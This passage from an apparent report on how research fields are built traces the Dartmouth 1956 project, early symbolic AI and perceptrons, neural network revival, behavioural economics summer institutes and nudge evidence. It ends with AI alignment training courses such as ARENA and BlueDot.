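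The best record of the summer comes from notes by two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. Grace Solomonoff used them to work out who was there in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. In May McCarthy had expected six people for the whole summer, three for four weeks and two for two weeks, or 64 person-weeks over an eight-week summer. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came, but only he, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at Harvard, stayed for all eight weeks. More, a student of Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, came for three weeks in Rochester's place. These four account for at most 27 person-weeks, and many of the others came for a day or less. Between three and eight people attended the daily sessions.

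Before the summer, Minsky had bet that the Dartmouth participants would reach "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters", but they mostly took turns describing their own projects. One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy tried to interest the group in working on chess together. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted the others to take more interest in his plan for a geometry program. Arthur Samuel thought checkers would work just as well as chess, and Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook. No group project followed.

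Fifty years later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy thought the main reason was that everyone had a research agenda and nobody was much deflected from it. More money might have kept people there longer, but it would not have given them a reason to drop their own work.

Some useful work did come out of the project. Rochester took Minsky's geometry idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. Ray Solomonoff wrote a report on how a machine might learn from examples, and a remark by McCarthy helped lead him to a general mathematical theory of prediction. Privately, Solomonoff listed among the summer's benefits getting an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is".

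McCarthy thought the main result was the idea of artificial intelligence as a branch of science, and he also credited the project with naming the subject. In 1958 he and Minsky told an official at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, and met with enthusiasm instead of "a blank stare". A name and a circle of acquaintances can help researchers found a discipline, but they don't necessarily give it a method.

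### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, of the RAND Corporation in California, and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, came for only a few days. They had a working program, which hardly anyone else had. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* dates the idea for it to December 1955. Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, had to fit it into the tiny memory of RAND's computer, according to Communications of the ACM.

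The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. One of them states that if p implies not-p, then not-p is true. The proof takes three steps:

1. Start from the axiom "(A or A) implies A".
2. Put not-p in place of A, which gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. In *Principia*, "p implies q" is defined as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p". The line becomes "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which is the theorem.

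Each step is trivial once found, but finding it requires choosing the right axiom and substitution from a huge number of possibilities. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the goal and trying similar known theorems first. This is symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols according to rules that people have written.

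McCarthy recalled Newell and Simon as the stars of the summer, but the other participants did not simply adopt their method. McCarthy liked their way of storing formulas as lists but disliked their programming language, and he designed his own, Lisp, in 1958. Newell and Simon kept calling the subject "complex information processing" for some years.

Minsky did change his approach. He had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks, but he later said that Ray Solomonoff's early ideas about symbolic learning had "completely replaced" that approach. He may have exaggerated, since he was writing a tribute to a friend, but Grace Solomonoff also found notes of many discussions between the two men that summer. Dartmouth may therefore be part of the reason Minsky, who later led the opposition to neural networks, turned away from them.

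### The RAND summer institute of 1958

Two years later Newell and Simon ran a course of their own at RAND's offices in Santa Monica. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) organised it with money from the Ford Foundation. *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* reports that Newell and Simon chose 17 psychologists and three sociologists from many more able applicants. The main session ran for three weeks from 30 June, and about three-quarters of the participants came a week early to learn basic programming.

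The students first took apart existing programs, including one that proved theorems and one that chose chess moves. They also learned Information Processing Language IV, which Newell's team had used to write both. By the end of the first week, nearly all of them had decided to write a psychologically serious program and run it before they left. The staff privately thought this unrealistic, because graduate students usually needed a semester to learn as much. In the second week the participants split into about half a dozen teams. The workrooms stayed open all night, and one night in the last week about a third of the group was still there at one in the morning.

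Ward Edwards and Edmund Klemmer were the first to get a program running, a simulation of how a person guesses which of two events will come next. Lyle Jones and George Miller's program generated a grammatical English sentence. Several other teams went home with programs still to debug and were promised that they could finish by correspondence.

This was much closer in form to the phage course than to Dartmouth. The participants shared a language and a computer, the teachers had working examples to show, and everyone could see whether a program ran. The participants came to agree that such languages were a natural way to state psychological theories, which is a larger claim than anyone could test in three weeks. A running program shows that a theory is precise enough to produce behaviour, but it does not show that people think that way.

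In the SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compared the participants' publications before and after. Nearly half of the students and staff noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, for example, moved from the statistics of measurement to simulating belief systems and elections. Roughly half of the students went on much as before. Heyck points out that some would have taken up simulation anyway, since they were interested enough to apply. The result was still better than Dartmouth's, where McCarthy remembered that people who mainly worked on other problems did not start on AI.

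Heyck also credits the institute with part of the spread of formal modelling through the social sciences, but his figures make it hard to separate the effect of teaching from growth by imitation. By about 1970, more than 60 per cent of articles in the leading journals of economics, political science, sociology and anthropology used models, against 31 per cent in *Psychological Review*. Psychologists had filled 17 of the 20 places on the course, so if it had been a major cause, psychology should have adopted models first.

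### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In July 1958, the month the RAND course ended, the Office of Naval Research showed the press a different kind of learning machine, the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had designed this early neural network. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The trainer shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when it gives a wrong answer, so nobody has to write rules for the task. The weights from a unit's active inputs go up if it should have fired and did not, and down if it fired when it should not have. Rosenblatt claimed that this procedure always finds suitable weights if any exist, and Minsky, who doubted it at first, conceded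 that the claim was correct.

In the demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious". Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes how little the machine could do. It judged similarity by how much two images overlapped, so it could not have told triangles from squares if they were about the same size and appeared at random positions.

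Exclusive-or is the simplest task that a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn. The unit must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs x and y, each either 0 or 1, their weights a and b, and the threshold t. The unit fires when ax + by is greater than t, so the four cases require that:

- with both inputs off, it stays silent, so t is at least 0;
- with only x on, it fires, so a is greater than t;
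- with only y on, it fires, so b is greater than t;
- with both on, it stays silent, so a + b is at most t.

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b must be greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the training goes on.

A second layer solves the problem. One middle unit fires if x + y is greater than 0.5, and another fires if x + y is greater than 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second unit's signal from the first's and fires if the result is greater than 0.5.

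| x | y | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined him at MIT in 1963, proved more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Rosenblatt's machine had a middle layer, but that layer's connections were fixed and only the last layer learned. Minsky and Papert considered parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs is on, which for two inputs is exclusive-or. They proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one middle unit is connected to every input. This is impractical for a large picture, whereas an ordinary computer can just count the inputs that are on.

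Everyone involved knew that networks with more layers could compute such things, but nobody had a good way to train them. When the output is wrong, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done but not what each middle unit should have done. Minsky and Papert wrote only briefly about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important problem.

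### Argument, money and posts

Many researchers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, shows that work on them had begun to decline several years before the book was published. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network, Minos, in 1966 and moved to symbolic robotics. Bernard Widrow, at Stanford University, had turned to antennas and telephone systems, where his learning rule worked well. Only Rosenblatt still had a perceptron group, and by then he could not get money for a large machine.

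According to Garvy's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, was the main funder of American AI through the field's first two booms. It backed the symbolic programmers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, who also had most of the access to computers. Marvin Denicoff, of the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer Rosenblatt $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they thought money and effort were "being dissipated" on neural networks.

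Olazaran concludes that the controversy ended because one side had stronger allies. In a 1996 article he attributed the outcome to the symbolic approach's "resource allocation system and authority structure". He started from the view that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was likely to find a social explanation. But the exclusive-or proof is not open to interpretation, and multilayer training was unsolved at the time. Denicoff and his predecessor, Marshall Yovits, both doubted that more money would have helped Rosenblatt much, though they had reason to defend their own decisions.

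But Olazaran has a strong case on multilayer networks. H. D. Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, correctly replied in 1970 that these networks were still mostly unexplored. Both sides were guessing, and the side with laboratories, students and ARPA's support prevailed. By 1976 Newell and Simon were citing the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach, but that absence is weak evidence when the competitors have lost their funding. The episode also fits the definition of lock-in, since money and posts kept researchers away from a question that Minsky and Papert themselves had left open.

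Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly in neuroscience and psychology, and a larger share of them than before were in Europe and Japan. Each had a post that did not depend on approval from American AI laboratories.

### San Diego and the summer schools

In 1979 two of these researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, organised a small meeting at La Jolla, near San Diego. Anderson told Olazaran that people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". The parallel distributed processing group grew out of this meeting and formed in 1981 at the University of California, San Diego. Over the next few years its members held small annual meetings with a few outsiders. Jerome Feldman, one of the outsiders, remembered the meetings as "very tough but intellectually supportive" and described the participants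 as a kind of revolutionary cell.

The group included converts as well as holdouts. David Rumelhart, one of its leaders, had taught both *Perceptrons* and a rival book on symbolic methods around 1970, and had adopted the symbolic approach. He changed his mind after struggling to explain how people use general knowledge to interpret what they see. Feldman and Dana Ballard also argued from the brain's speed. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet a person recognises a face in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. AI programs of the time needed millions, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

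Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution to the training problem in 1986. Back-propagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the output slightly, then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the output is 0.6 and should be 1. The error is 0.4, and the slope of the usual curve at that point is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the output unit's share of the correction is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. A middle unit with an activity of 0.5, joined to the output by a weight of 2, has a slope of 0.25, so its share is 0.096 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.048. The trainer raises the weights from the middle unit's active inputs in proportion to that share, and repeats the process over many examples. A network trained this way can learn exclusive-or.

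Others, including Paul Werbos in 1974, had independently worked out versions of back-propagation, so its invention did not depend on the San Diego group. But the group's two volumes of 1986 brought it to most researchers' attention. By then Hinton had moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the successor to Simon's old institute. The university hosted a summer school on these "connectionist" models the same year. A group photograph posted by Rutgers, probably from that school, shows Yann LeCun and David Parker, who had each found a form of back-propagation on their own. It also shows Michael Jordan and Stanislas Dehaene, who became leaders in machine learning and neuroscience respectively. Most of the people in the photograph were graduate students.

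The school met again in 1988, 1990 and 1993. *Proceedings of the 1993 Connectionist Models Summer School* (Mozer, Smolensky and colleagues) describes two intense weeks of lectures, workshops and informal discussion for students from fields as far apart as physics and cognitive science. As with the phage course, nobody tracked the applicants who did not get in, so the students' later careers are better evidence of whom the schools attracted than of what they taught.

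### The CIFAR programme

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when many machine learning researchers came to prefer methods with firmer mathematical guarantees. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now known as CIFAR. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, directed by Hinton. Its members included LeCun, by then in New York, and Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal. CIFAR paid for members in different cities to meet regularly, and the programme ran summer schools for their students.

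In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way of training networks with many layers by first preparing the layers one at a time. Bengio's and LeCun's groups soon developed related methods, and this work persuaded more people that deep networks were worth trying. Researchers later found that they could usually skip the programme's layer-by-layer preparation if they had enough labelled examples, but the interest it created lasted longer.

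A result in 2012 convinced most of the field. Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and entered it in an annual image-recognition contest. With five guesses per picture, the network missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

### Computing power and data

That network learned by back-propagation, and its general design dated back to LeCun's work in the late 1980s. The biggest change was in the equipment. Krizhevsky used two graphics processors made for video games, and the photographs came from a project others had run for a different purpose. One could conclude that the communities preserved the method until hardware made it useful, and that others would have picked it up then anyway.

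Several people have made similar arguments. Yovits told Olazaran that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period", before engineers could put large circuits on a chip. A reader of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online history, commented that early computers saved silicon by reusing one small processor for everything, while a neural network built in hardware needs a great deal of it. The essayist Gwern wrote of ARPA's 1980s computing programme that "man proposes but Nature disposes", meaning that projects failed because the technology was not ready, whoever ran them.

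A forecast by Terrence Sejnowski, a member of the San Diego group, supports them. In 1987 he estimated that simulating the brain would take about 10^15 operations a second, or 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could then do. Costs had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected a computer that fast to cost $3 million by about 2015. The estimate was rough and Krizhevsky needed far less computing power, but someone in 1987 who looked only at the trend in computing prices would have placed the breakthrough in roughly the right decade.

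Hardware explains the earlier delay less well. The exclusive-or network above has only nine adjustable numbers, counting thresholds. Training it by back-propagation takes perhaps a few million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of the 1960s could have done within minutes. That would have been enough to answer the question Minsky and Papert left open in 1969, though not to recognise photographs. Researchers could have had the method more than a decade before they took it up, and the loss of people and money is a likelier reason for the delay than inadequate hardware.

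It is harder to argue that the CIFAR programme itself was essential. In 2011, a year before Krizhevsky's result, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, used a deep network trained on graphics processors to win a contest in recognising traffic signs. They were not part of the programme, but they belonged to another small group that had kept working on neural networks while the approach was unpopular. Their success is therefore evidence that CIFAR in particular was not needed, though it does not count against the value of such groups. If every such group had given up, researchers with fast processors could still have read about back-propagation, but they would have had to relearn how to make it work.

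## The summer institutes in behavioural economics

While CIFAR helped keep an unfashionable approach alive, two other private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation, tried to create a new field. From 1983 they backed a handful of psychologists and economists, and from 1994 Russell Sage paid for a summer school to train their successors. Of the historical cases in this report, this is the closest to deliberate field-building, and donors are now attempting something similar in AI alignment.

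### The assumption of consistent self-interest

Standard economic theory describes a person who has stable preferences and works out which option best satisfies them before choosing it. Economists knew that real people make mistakes, but many expected the mistakes to cancel out, or the people who made them to lose out in markets. Richard Thaler, a young economist in Rochester, New York, collected stories that did not fit the theory. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, he asks why people are keener to go to a game if they have paid more for the ticket. The money is gone whether they go or not, so the price should make no difference. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) groups such departures from the theory under Thaler's "three bounds", or limits on people's rationality, willpower and self-interest.

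Thaler had anecdotes but no theory until he read the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two Israeli psychologists who argued that people's errors are predictable. Their prospect theory of 1979 holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some starting point, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Kahneman, Thaler and Jack Knetsch later tested one consequence by giving coffee mugs to 22 of 44 students at random and letting them trade. About 11 mugs should have changed hands, but no more than four did in any of the four rounds, because the typical owner wanted about twice what the typical buyer would pay, a gap Thaler called the endowment effect.

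### Two foundations and a small group

Eric Wanner, a psychologist who had become an academic editor, joined Sloan in 1982 and wanted to bring psychology and economics together. In a recollection reprinted by the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman says he told Wanner that he doubted anyone could honestly spend much on such a project. He saw no use in funding psychologists who hoped to change economics, and said the money should go to economists who were open to psychology. Sloan's first grant in the area paid for Thaler to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman in Vancouver.

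*A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) reports that Sloan's original plan for the programme also covered the work of Herbert Simon, who had helped to write the Logic Theorist. Simon had argued since the 1950s that people search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than maximising anything. He wanted to replace the theory of rational choice, whereas Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler kept it as the standard for a good decision and described how people fall short of it. By 1985 their approach dominated the programme.

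Bhide recounts in *Richard Thaler & Co* that in 1985 Wanner and his grantees decided to promote research on financial markets, because economists thought irrational behaviour mattered least there. Finance also offered databases with hundreds of thousands of share prices, which were harder to dismiss than a few hundred students' answers to a questionnaire. The research still met a rough reception. Wanner recalled that at a conference in Chicago in 1986 some financial economists tried to "laugh it out of existence".

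Wanner became president of the Russell Sage Foundation that year and continued the programme there. In 1992 the foundation replaced it with the cheaper Behavioral Economics Roundtable, whose members were researchers in the field. The foundation reported in 2013 that the Roundtable had 28 members, who gave small grants to younger scholars, ran a book series and taught the summer course. Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as both fostering the new community and acting as its gatekeeper. The foundation spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics in roughly the first 25 years of its programme, a sum Wanner called "not princely".

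Five of the group, including Thaler and George Loewenstein, also spent a year together at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), where Kuhn had noticed decades earlier how little social scientists agreed on. Heukelom (2011), in *Building and Defining Behavioral Economics*, quotes Loewenstein's recollection of a meeting there to decide what to call their work. Loewenstein wanted "psychological economics" but lost to Thaler. Loewenstein placed the meeting in 1994, but CASBS dates the group's stay to 1997–98.

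### Two weeks every other summer

The summer school was Kahneman's idea. He, Thaler and Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, organised the first one at Berkeley in 1994, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institutes*. The foundation has generally held it every second year since, for about 30 doctoral students and new faculty. It has usually lasted two weeks, though only eight days of classes were planned for the sixteenth, in summer 2026. David Laibson and Matthew Rabin, both now at Harvard, have led it since 2004. The foundation budgeted $127,025 for the 1996 institute and $199,998 for the 2026 one, or less than $7,000 a participant.

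The Russell Sage Foundation and Laibson have made public the timetables from 2006 to 2022. They show up to four lectures a day of about 70 minutes each, followed on many afternoons by office hours. Visiting teachers stayed for a few days and met students individually. The students discussed their own research plans but did no experiments together, so the format was less like that of Cold Spring Harbor or the RAND institute than the course's reputation might suggest. From 2012 the second lecture was called "Normal-Science Behavioral Economics", after Kuhn's term for research within an established paradigm.

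Two of the four lectures on the first day in 2006 were about present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. The usual model is a good example of what the course taught. A person choosing today values a plan at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is today's satisfaction, u₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The factor δ is in the standard theory too, and makes each further day count slightly less. The new factor, β, shrinks everything that is not happening now. If β is 1, the standard theory returns.

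Suppose a visit to the gym takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of better health later. To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ be 1 and β be 0.5. Going today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so the person stays at home. Going next week is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1, because the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the person plans to go. When next week comes, going is worth −2 again. The person sincerely plans to go but stays at home every time, even though their tastes have not changed.

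Economists could adopt this model without giving up their methods. It adds one number to the old theory, and they can estimate that number from data and compare it with 1. On the last day of the 2006 institute, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier lectured on their search for the behaviour the model describes in the attendance records of American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and came 4.3 times on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Many had apparently overestimated how often they would go.

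### Meeting economists' standards

An experiment in 1979 had already shown the value of meeting economists' standards. Psychologists had found that people often choose a safe bet over a long shot, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Two Caltech economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the result. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that psychologists had a reputation for deceiving their subjects and that earlier subjects had mostly made imaginary choices. They ran the experiment outside psychology and paid people real money, but the pattern persisted. Economists found this failed refutation by other economists more persuasive than they would have found another psychology experiment.

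Behavioural economics' later success followed the same pattern. National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) attributes the field's wide acceptance to models that start from the standard theory and to evidence from outside the laboratory. It calls the summer schools "equally important", because few universities taught the subject at the time. The course was also designed for people who could write such models. Russell Sage Foundation's *Behavioral Economics (BE)* invites psychologists and lawyers to apply only if they have advanced training in formal economics.

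An older generation of behavioural economists followed Simon and George Katona, a psychologist at Michigan who surveyed consumers. By the end of the 1980s they had a society, several journals and two handbooks, but most economists ignored them. This older group favoured specialist journals and attacked the standard theory outright, while Thaler's group published in the leading general journals. The older group also had no backer like Wanner and no summer school on this scale, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of formal models or money. Timing mattered too. Svorenčík and Truc point out that Simon had criticised economics when the discipline was confident, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's ideas arrived when several of its main programmes were in trouble and economists were turning to empirical work.

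Economics already had a paradigm in the 1980s. In *Behavioral Economics*, Thaler (2016) rejects the idea that his field caused a revolution and proposes keeping the standard theories while adding others that describe real behaviour. Newcomers to the institutes could therefore adopt a settled view of what counts as a result. The organisers taught them to work within that view, which is easier than creating one.

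### Careers of the alumni

Russell Sage Foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute* states that most leaders of the field were once students at one of its institutes. The alumni include Laibson; Terrance Odean, who studies investors; and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became head of research at the American government's new consumer finance agency. The claim comes from the organisation that paid for the course, and Laibson is one of its trustees. It may still be true, but with about 480 places over sixteen institutes, the share of students who became leaders could be low even if most leaders attended.

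Selection makes both figures hard to interpret. In Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics* (2026), the organisers ask referees for an applicant's approximate rank in the doctoral class and for comparisons with previous participants, and they require applicants to explain their interest in the subject. If a course admits 30 of the strongest young economists who already want to enter a small field, many of the field's future leaders will pass through it even if they learn nothing there. Laibson finished a doctorate on present bias in 1994, the year of the first institute, so the course did not give him his topic.

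Camerer considers the institutes, "dollar for dollar", the best investment any foundation has made in social science. He may be right about the network they created, since students from many countries, most of whom did not yet have jobs, met each other and the field's founders. But he organised the first four institutes, and nobody seems to have compared the students with rejected applicants. The phage course lacked that comparison too, but it would be easier to make here because the organisers choose from a large pool.

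### Gigerenzer's objection

The course's founders measured behaviour against the theory of rational choice, an approach Heukelom puts at the centre of his history of the field. Economists had traditionally separated what is from what ought to be. The new field instead paired a norm of rational choice with a description of how people depart from it, so any departure looked like an error. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has disputed this approach since the early 1990s. He argues that simple rules often work well because they fit the environment in which people use them, and that researchers should judge a rule by how well it works there.

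His best-known example is a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger. If you recognise only one, you choose that one. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people, and reported that about two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they could use the rule, but the Americans knew both cities and could not.

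A calculation shows how ignorance can help people judge which of two cities is larger. The pairs are drawn at random from 100 cities. The calculation assumes that a recognised city is larger than an unrecognised one 80 per cent of the time, that someone who recognises both is right 60 per cent of the time, and that someone who recognises neither guesses.

| Cities recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with both | Pairs with neither | Correct answers |
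|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 68% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The person who knows half the cities does best, but this result depends entirely on the 80 per cent figure. If recognition had nothing to do with size, the same person would be right only 52 per cent of the time and would do worse than someone who knew every city.

Kahneman and Tversky could accept all of this, because they had said from the start that such rules usually help and sometimes cause serious errors. Others in their tradition had found, for example, that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, when asthma killed about twenty times as many. Tornadoes come to mind easily because they make the news, so a rule that works for cities misleads people about causes of death. Thaler went further than his teachers, and Bhide quotes him as writing that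 mental illusions should be considered "the rule rather than the exception", which is much closer to the view that Gigerenzer attacked.

Gigerenzer's exchange with Kahneman and Tversky in *Psychological Review* in 1996 was mostly about probability. Kahneman and Tversky had described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer replied that far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 such women belong to each group. He also complained that labels such as "representativeness" (judging by resemblance) were too vague to predict when an error would occur. Kahneman and Tversky answered that they had already reported the effect of asking for counts in 1983, and that the error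 returns when each person judges only one of the two groups and so can't compare the answers.

Both sides accepted most of the data. They disagreed about which standard to apply and how closely the puzzles resemble ordinary life, and no single experiment could settle either question. Lwoff, by contrast, had been able to offer sceptics of lysogeny an effect they could produce themselves. Gigerenzer did have a rival centre, with a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and its own summer institute. But economists could fit present bias into their models more easily than his collection of rules for different environments. In 2010 he and Nathan Berg objected to this approach, arguing that adding a psychological factor to a formula for maximising utility does not describe how anyone decides.

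None of the published timetables from 2006 to 2022 lists Gigerenzer as a teacher, though they include lectures on errors in probabilistic reasoning. Students may have read him anyway. Simon's influence faded in a similar way. Svorenčík and Truc report that today's behavioural economists very rarely cite the older literature. They quote the economist Peter Earl, who says a cynic would think the newcomers had "airbrushed" their predecessors out, while a more charitable reader would suppose they did not know the work. A course that starts with prospect theory could leave students unaware of the earlier work without anyone intending to erase it.

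### Published nudges and all nudges

Russell Sage's turn towards policy in 1992 eventually led to the field's most famous product, the nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is set up without removing options or changing their cost much, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in a 2008 book. The British government created a "nudge unit" in 2010, and in 2017 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted 202 institutions applying behavioural research to public policy. The US National Institutes of Health funded no grants containing the word "nudge" before 2010, but awarded $15 million to such projects in 2019.

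In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) tested whether the impressive published evidence for nudges was representative. They obtained every randomised trial, published or not, that two of the largest American nudge units had run. One unit belonged to the federal government, and the other mainly helped cities improve letters and emails about such things as paying bills on time. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with ones published in academic journals, which they took from two earlier reviews.

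| | Journal trials | All trials by the two units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in people taking the action | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the gap, and small samples made it worse. Suppose that 26 per cent of people would act without a nudge, roughly the average implied by the journal figures, and that a trial has 200 people in each group. With groups that small, chance differences are so large that the nudge must appear to add about 8.6 percentage points before the result is significant by the usual test. If the true effect is 1.4 points, most such trials find no significant effect and go unpublished. In the published ones, chance has inflated the effect about sixfold. The units' trials averaged more than 180,000 people,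 enough to detect an effect of well under one point, and DellaVigna and Linos also included the trials that found no significant effect. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the kinds of nudge tested.

Researchers who relied on the journals overestimated the effects of nudges. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' results, most forecasters guessed too high, but practitioners who worked on nudges were "almost perfectly calibrated", presumably because they had seen the failures. In 2022 another team went further and concluded that published trials give no evidence for nudging after correction for publication bias. That conclusion is too pessimistic about nudges in general, since the units' smaller average effect was clearly above zero and did not depend on what journals accepted. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines why effects differ so much between settings,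 using a collection of 123 trials and several large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination.

The comparison is strong evidence of selective publication but only weak evidence of lock-in, because journals in medicine and psychology also favour striking results, whatever theory their authors hold. One of the institute's regular teachers published the correction in a leading economics journal, so behavioural economists did not shut out the result. DellaVigna also lectured at the 2022 institute on the transparency and reliability of behavioural research. Sloan has helped to pay for another summer school, described in NYU's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior*, on whether imperfect attention and perception are the single cause of many known biases.

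Both samples consist of nudges, so the trials cannot show whether a tax, a regulation or a better pension system would have done more. In 2022 Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater argued that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had concentrated on fixing individuals and drawn attention away from reforming the systems people live in. More than 200 institutions and a steady supply of grants now support behavioural policy, which gives many researchers a professional reason to prefer the individual approach. But Loewenstein's criticism has not made him an outsider, and the organisers listed him among the visiting teachers for 2026.

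## Residential programmes and courses in AI alignment

The Russell Sage Foundation spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics over about 25 years. *Financial Transparency*, published by ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025 alone. MATS is one of the programmes that now train people for AI alignment and for AI safety, the wider field that also covers misuse and security. A newcomer in late 2026 can start with a free online reading course, take a full-time course in coding or mathematics, and then apply for a research fellowship lasting several months. Most of these programmes prepare people to work on problems that established researchers have already defined. The organisers of AFFINE, a seminar first held in the spring of 2026, wanted participants to ask whether anyone has defined the main problem properly.

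### Courses in reading, coding and mathematics

BlueDot Impact describes its courses as the main way into the field. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread over either six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by an expert. The course covers the main techniques, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network). BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the field's main donor, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), among BlueDot's backers.

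BlueDot Impact calls itself a talent pipeline. Its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to employers, and it offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to work in the field. If Polanyi is right about tacit knowledge, 30 hours of reading and discussion should teach people what researchers are working on, but not much about how to do the work.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, is closer to the phage course because students learn techniques by carrying them out. Its eighth round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. The organisers chose participants using a coding test and interviews, and preferred people who were likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general.

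The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks and includes a day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. In the second week, students reproduce important results in interpretability. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations. The last week is for students' own projects. Students program in pairs, and an algorithm uses their daily feedback to match people who work well together.

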